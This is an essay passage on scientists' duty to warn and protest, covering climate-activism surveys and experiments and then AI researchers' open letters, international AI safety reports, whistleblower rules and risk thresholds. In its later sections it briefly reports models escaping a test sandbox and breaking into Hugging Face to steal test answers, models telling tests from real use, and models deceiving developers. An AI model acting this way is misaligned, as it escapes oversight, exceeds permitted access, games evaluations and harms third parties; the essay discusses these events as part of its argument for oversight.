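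Capstick and colleagues also think an arrest shows a scientist's sincerity in a way that a paper cannot. People judge sincerity partly by what a speaker is willing to give up, and a scientist who announces an emergency and then goes back to the laboratory may not seem to mean it. They answer the objection that scientists should be neutral by arguing that giving evidence to powerful people and trusting them to use it well is itself a political position, and often a naive one.

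They argue that scientists should break the law only over a serious and unjust threat to people's lives or well-being, when the action avoids harm and might work, and after trying other methods. Scientists should also accept the risk of arrest, which shows respect for the law in general. The requirement to try other methods first is the hardest to meet. Scientists have issued plenty of warnings, but few have stood for office or helped to bring a case like the Dutch one.

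All six authors declared that they had taken part in and supported such groups, so they were partly defending their own conduct. Other scientists have been punished for theirs. In December 2022 the earth scientist Rose Abramoff and a colleague carried a protest banner onto the stage at a scientific conference, and her employer, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, dismissed her.

### What scientists do and would do

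The largest source on scientists' own behaviour is a survey of 9,220 researchers in 115 countries, which Dablander, Sachisthal and colleagues (2024) report in *Climate change engagement of scientists*. It covered every discipline. UC San Diego's *Climate crisis survey reveals scientists willingness to act and barriers to action* gives some of the results: 83% were worried about climate change, and 91% thought that limiting it would take fundamental changes in social, political and economic systems. About half were flying less. *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate* compares what they were already doing with what they said they were willing to do:

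| Activity | Already doing it | Willing to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Climate advocacy | 29% | 58% |
| Legal protest | 23% | 47% |
| Civil disobedience | 10% | 45% |

People who care about the climate are more likely to answer a survey about it, so these figures are probably too high for scientists in general. If researchers willing to commit civil disobedience were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the 45% would correspond to about 21% of those invited. If the same were true of researchers who had already committed it, the 10% would fall to less than 4%.

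Saying yes on a questionnaire is also easy and safe, while acting takes time and may put a scientist's job at risk. Scientists who held back mentioned both concerns, and also said that they feared losing credibility or didn't know how to begin. Some may also have been waiting for others to start, like the thousand astronomers with the same data.

### Does it persuade anyone?

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, tested whether a scientist's involvement makes a protest more persuasive. They showed 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed or joined the protest, and in others no scientist appeared. The scientist's involvement did not turn readers against drilling, and it did not noticeably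 increase their support for the activists or the share of a possible $100 prize that they offered to climate groups.

Fraser's involvement did not reduce trust in environmental scientists as a group either. The data were about 38 times as likely if his involvement had no effect as if it had one. For trust in Fraser himself, the ratio was below 2, which is very weak evidence. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, add that the experiment included no scientist who stayed out of the protest, so it could not show how joining or endorsing a protest affects trust compared with staying out.

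In two experiments, Thürmer and colleagues asked each participant to rate two scientists on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first, 491 Americans rated the competence of a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians at 5.44 on average, and that of a scientist who gave public lectures and spoke to the media at 5.65. In the second, 636 Americans read about one scientist whom police had arrested for trying to block a railway and another who taught and organised lectures. They trusted the arrested scientist's expertise less, at an average of 5.42 against 6.24, and also trusted that scientist's whole field less, at 5.13 against 5.52.

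The second experiment may exaggerate the loss of trust, because participants read about the two scientists in a row and would notice the contrast. The teacher was also described as answering questions openly and providing "evidence-based information", which would make almost anyone look trustworthy, while the activist urged "drastic action". Some loss of trust still seems likely, and participants said they were less inclined to change their own habits after reading about the activist. An earlier experiment by Friedman found that a scientist's arrest made students more worried about the climate and did not reduce their trust, but those students were mostly left-leaning.

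Large climate protests do not seem to change many minds either. In *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments around a German national election. Learning how many people had joined major climate demonstrations made participants think the movement was more effective, but did not change their environmental attitudes or how they intended to vote.

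Protest can also work without persuading bystanders, by getting a subject into the news or making a policy hard to defend. According to *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, some studies find that disruptive climate protest reduces support, while others find that it increases concern and media coverage. An individual scientist who gets arrested, though, would probably persuade few people and might lose some trust. The case for getting arrested has to rest on the pressure that a whole movement exerts, and the experiments give little reason to think a scientist adds more to that pressure than any other citizen.

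### Looking for the obstacle

Gottstein had suggested a less dramatic answer in 1993, academy committees that would find out why proposals came to nothing. A year later he told the president of Germany's main research funding agency that he wanted to extend this work to the psychological, historical, legal, economic and political causes of the problems. As usual, he wanted options instead of "recommendations", including the option of leaving things alone.

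Glavovic and colleagues oppose more social science research because the existing research has not led to enough action. But they also say that the natural and technical sciences have received most of the funding. Indra Overland and Benjamin Sovacool estimated in 2020 that only 0.12% of the research funding they examined had gone to the social science of reducing emissions. It is a little early to give up on social science when it has received so little funding.

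Canada's carbon price shows both the value and the limits of such research. Voters dislike carbon prices because they raise the cost of fuel, so from 2019 the federal government returned most of the money to households. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found in 2022 that many Canadians did not know about the payments or underestimated them, and that the payments had done little to increase support. The government dropped the charge on consumers in 2025. It had addressed the well-known objection to higher costs, but research before the launch might have revealed that many people would not realise how much they were getting back.

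Cottey, a chemist, recommends listening to people's reasons for resisting, because pressing them harder in the wrong way makes them defensive. He would include fear of change and the appeal of consumer goods among those reasons. Some people may also understand the warning but dislike the remedy. Cottey's own remedies include limits on personal income and wealth, which people can reject while accepting that the world is warming.

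When the obstacle is a company that profits from delay, research can expose its lobbying but cannot stop it. Elliott is right that somebody then has to apply pressure. But scientists who want to help would do better to find out first whether the obstacle is a lobby, a badly designed tax or a real disagreement about what matters.

### Who gets to choose the risk?

Knowing about a danger does not give anyone the right to decide for other people what to do about it. Scientist Rebellion, quoted by Euronews (2025), says academics have "implicit authority and legitimacy, which is the basis of political power". This worries democratic critics of the movement. People trust scientists because they are good at finding things out, and voters never meant that trust as a mandate to govern.

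Fossen, a political philosopher who has joined such protests, replies that academics can protest without claiming to know best. He accepts Oreskes's idea that scientists should act as sentinels, but adds that a warning cannot work if fossil-fuel companies spend decades spreading doubt about it. He thinks academics in other fields, even those who study ancient clay tablets, should help get the warning heard. He does not think any policy follows directly from the science. He thinks protesters may demand that governments take the findings seriously, while accepting that people can reasonably disagree about the response.

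This answers part of the objection, because blocking a road is far less drastic than taking over a government. But knowledge of a danger cannot be enough to justify the blockade. If it were, a physicist who fears a nuclear accident and another who fears that closing reactors will heat the planet could both justifiably block the same power station to demand opposite policies. Fossen's argument avoids this only because it also requires broad agreement among experts and deliberate obstruction by vested interests.

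It also matters whether people have knowingly accepted the risk. Fossen borrows an example from John Stuart Mill, who thought we should warn someone about to cross an unsafe bridge, but not stop him by force if he understands the danger and still wants to cross. Fossen argues that societies have not knowingly chosen climate change, because governments promised in Paris to keep warming well below 2 °C. But people can sincerely want a result and still refuse to do what it requires, as when someone gives up on a diet.

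In June 2021, 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have raised the price of petrol by up to 12 centimes a litre and added a charge to plane tickets. The government, parliament and most large parties supported the law, and every voter received an official booklet with the arguments on both sides. Oil importers helped to fund the opposition, which campaigned on the cost. Two years later, 59.1% approved a target of net zero emissions by 2050, with subsidies for new heating systems instead of new taxes.

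The voters had evidently rejected a way of paying for climate policy more than the policy itself. Scientists would have misread the first result if they had attributed it to ignorance and responded with more warnings. Offering another option was more useful.

The case is harder when voters reject every option. Mill's walker risks only his own life, but people who vote down all climate policy also endanger farmers in Bangladesh and unborn children, who cannot vote in Switzerland. Scientists, like anyone else, then have good reason to keep objecting, and perhaps to break the law peacefully. But the farmers and children did not elect the scientists either, so the scientists still have no right to overturn the vote.

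## How have AI researchers taken up this duty?

In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, announced that he had left Google after ten years. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about how this would affect Google. He told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

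AI researchers have since worked at all four of Gottstein and Matz's levels, though not equally. In science, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, turned his research towards safety. Specialised teams now also test new models for dangerous abilities. In education, the charity BlueDot Impact runs free online courses on AI safety. But the public has mostly seen researchers' warnings, and governments have mostly seen their policy advice.

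### What the letters asked for

Researchers and company employees have signed a series of public statements, and their requests have varied a good deal.

| Date | Statement | Who signed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | AI researchers and technology figures | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority |
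| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | More than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates | An international agreement by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and thousands of others | A ban on building AI that surpasses human abilities, until two conditions hold |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies | Tools that would make it possible to slow AI development |

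The one-sentence statement of May 2023 put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It named no remedy, so the signatories kept strictly to the options rule. The lack of a remedy also made it easy for the heads of AI companies to sign and then carry on as before.

The 2025 statement on superintelligence is much more specific. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) records that it was published by the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the pause letter. More than 29,000 people had signed by the time TPUSA, a conservative student organisation, reported on it. They wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, and strong public support for it. Requiring public support respects the point that knowing about a danger does not entitle scientists to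 decide for everyone else. The consensus condition could keep the ban in place for a very long time, since AI researchers rarely agree about superintelligence.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement from inside the AI industry. Willison (2026) reports that it had 1,171 signatures in one early version and 1,324 within a few days. The signatories included Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that they did not ask any company to slow down now. These employees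 were asking the government to create an option that did not yet exist, whereas Gottstein and Matz want scientists to describe the options a government has.

The careful wording helped people with different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that survival required coordinating "to slow down the race", but Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the text. The statement is therefore not simply a protest by employees against their managers.

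The prisoner's dilemma explains why AI researchers turned to the government. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a result worth 3. If both race, each gets 1, because the world becomes more dangerous. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1. A penalty of 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice in both cases. Against a rival that slows down, a company would get 2 by racing and 3 by slowing down. Against a rival that races, it would get −1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. But a government can only penalise racing that it can detect, and it cannot penalise companies abroad without an agreement.

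AI differs from the case of the thousand astronomers, where a single warning was enough. Many people are now willing to warn about AI, but one careful company cannot slow the whole field.

Other letters have dealt with narrower questions. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI figures called for action on economic disruption, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that earlier that year nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist American military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The employees' letter resembles the Göttingen declaration of 1957, but it asked employers to refuse the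 work, whereas the Göttingen scientists refused to do it themselves.

A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, without waiting for governments. The letter said the companies had "the technical expertise and the moral responsibility" to address challenges they had set in motion. It thus based their duty on both their ability to help and their role in causing the problem. AI companies are among the few groups to which both reasons clearly apply.

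### Two panels, one chairman

Governments also wanted advice they could compare with the companies' own statements. In November 2023, thirty countries commissioned a scientific assessment at a summit at Bletchley Park, Britain. According to the encyclopedia entry *International AI Safety Report*, 96 experts led by Bengio wrote the first full edition, which appeared on 29 January 2025. A shorter update followed that October because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

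The second edition, published in February by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers malicious uses of AI, such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of human control; and wider effects on jobs and human autonomy. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. It also finds that models have become better at telling a test from real use. This is a typical latent problem, because a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

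Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. This is another case of inductive risk, and Bengio and colleagues leave governments to decide which error is worse. Their report makes no specific policy recommendations, but readers can easily mistake its chapter on how societies can become more resilient for advice. The policy institute IISD, for example, summarised the report as calling for stronger critical infrastructure and tools to detect AI-generated content.

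Bengio, who chairs the report, signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. A disclaimer says the report does not necessarily represent the chair's views, much like Martin Rees's distinction between speaking as an expert and speaking as a citizen. A better safeguard is that the contributors disagree with one another. They include Hinton as well as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the best-known critics of predictions of catastrophe. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say. The report lists China among the countries that nominated advisers, but not the United States, where most of the leading companies are.

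The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity (United Nations, 2026). The United States voted against their appointment, although one of them, Martha Palmer, is American. In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel says it has a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" to document where scientists agree and disagree. It published the report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments discussed it in Geneva. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

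The preliminary report covers seven areas, from the science itself to economics, human rights and child safety, so it is broader than Bengio and colleagues' second edition. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) highlights the panel's finding that two countries have about 90% of the computing power behind the leading systems. The panel also warned that little time may be left to write common rules. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know", and told governments not to wait (UN News, 2026). Unlike the panel's role, his includes urging governments to act.

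The UN panel's co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate who presented the call for red lines at the United Nations in 2025. At least one other panel member, Teresa Ludermir, advised on Bengio and colleagues' report. If the panel's assessment agrees with that report, governments should therefore not count them as two independent opinions.

### Warnings from the people who build it

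Many of those who warn about AI work for the companies that build it, and some run them. Sherwood Rowland, by contrast, did not work for the companies that made CFCs, and they attacked him. The scientists of the Franck Report had helped to build the bomb but had no financial stake in it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Amodei has acknowledged the awkwardness. In January 2026 he listed AI companies themselves among the main sources of risk, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports.

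Much of the evidence also comes from the companies. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model without the company's permission, whereas anyone with a balloon and the right instruments could look for CFCs in the stratosphere. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

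Outsiders can check some of this evidence. Hugging Face detected the break-in, stopped it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough for them to form an emergency review group. Cryptographers can work through a mathematical attack themselves, but they would have to rely on the company's own account of how often a model deceives its developers.

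Embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees, are meant to fill this gap. Anthropic has begun working with some, and a voluntary agreement signed at the White House in September 2026 recommended similar steps across the industry. These evaluators could make the companies' evidence much more credible if they are allowed to publish bad news without the companies' permission.

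### The charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why someone who fears AI would build it. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology, and that a careful company can influence others because they compete for the same staff and customers. He admits that a company has more influence if it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. He now wants to go slower, but he regards a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

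Amodei's essay outlines a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. They would also have to limit how quickly they use AI to build better AI, waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. The government could block training or a release. Amodei reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model for six weeks. This step is modest but more persuasive than a signature, because the company gives something up by delaying.

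On the same day, OpenAI's founders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies can afford the fixed cost of audits but small ones cannot.

His objection has some force, depending on which companies the rules cover. An earlier draft bill by Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That much training would take about 7 million hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, and would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up could afford that, and the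 price will fall as chips improve. Sacks said at the time that some of the ideas could be reasonable if they were limited to the real leaders. Lawmakers can limit the rules in this way by setting a higher threshold and adding a test of company size. California's law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations and applies its heaviest duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

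Safety advocates complained that the same draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and finds it inadequate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised changes.

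The two complaints are compatible, since a law could burden small rivals and still require little of Anthropic. But neither shows that the danger is imaginary. A company can profit from a true warning, as makers of smoke alarms do. The sensible response is to check the evidence and have somebody else write the law. Noah (2026) takes roughly this view in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, favouring regulation but not leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Lawmakers also learn more from what a company asks for in private than from its chief executive's essays, which is why the leaked draft did so much damage.

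So far the warnings have changed little in American law. Amodei first called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, and the heads of the other leading companies supported him within hours. Eleven weeks later, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, had reported in October that Washington was losing patience with the AI leaders. Distrust of the adviser's motives seems to matter a great deal here, though it is not on Gottstein and Matz's list of reasons for ignoring advice.

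### A right to warn

An employee who publicly disputes the company's account may lose their job and a lot of money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them or take back shares that people had already earned.

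That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Hinton and Bengio endorsed it. The employees asked companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it financially.
- Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
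- Companies would let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and that much of what worried them was not illegal, since a company could build something extremely dangerous without breaking any rule.

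California's law, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees who report that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer has broken a law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

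The Californian law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a danger while working on something else may have to rely on older laws. It covers reports to the authorities and within the company, but not to the press. VandeHei and Allen mention reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. The public knows this because some of them talked to a journalist, which the fourth principle of the 2024 letter would have covered if they had tried the other channels first.

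### How strong must the evidence be?

Many AI researchers think the warnings do harm. LeCun has dismissed fears that AI will take over the world. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to the pause letter by saying that imagined future dangers distract people from present ones, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who may build advanced AI, since restrictions could concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few systems.

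In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with the risks of today. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Someone who wants the danger taken seriously therefore has to show only that it is not negligible, while someone who wants to set it aside has to be almost certain that it won't happen. Price did not claim to know which side was right about AI, but he argued that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain, especially when leading researchers such as Stuart Russell disagreed with them.

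Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials were scornful, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. All seven astronauts died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Price points out that NASA at least had a procedure for hearing the engineers, whereas in 2023 nobody had clear responsibility for AI. At an AI company, the person who gives the warning may also be the one who approves the launch.

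For AI, he suggests a very rough upper limit on risk, taken from aviation. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. It is unclear what would count as a flight in AI, perhaps the release of a new model. Even this limit is lenient by the standard Adrian Kent applied to particle colliders, because a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 expected deaths.

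Price accepts the general worry that, if tiny probabilities count, anyone could block any project by describing a big enough disaster. He says that one has to consider the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that in AI their estimates are far from tiny. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such numbers are little more than guesses, since nothing comparable has happened before. Their objection is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure, but it doesn't justify treating the probability as zero.

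Events since 2023 have weakened the claim that the danger is purely hypothetical. According to Ball, Amodei agrees with the critics that the pause letter was premature, because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or carry out cyberattacks. The models that broke into Hugging Face could do both. The break-in makes it harder to separate present risks from future ones, a separation Price never thought was sensible. It does not show that AI could end humanity, and one could see it as a serious but ordinary security failure.

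His principle is less helpful when the precaution could also lead to disaster. If Amodei is right, a country that stopped alone might let an authoritarian state gain control of the world's most powerful technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear that tight restrictions would concentrate power at home. Someone who applies a low bar to extinction has to apply it to these dangers too, so the principle no longer automatically favours one side. It works best for measures that cost little and close off few choices, such as independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and research into how to verify a slowdown. A ban on superintelligence needs a further argument that stopping is less risky than going on.
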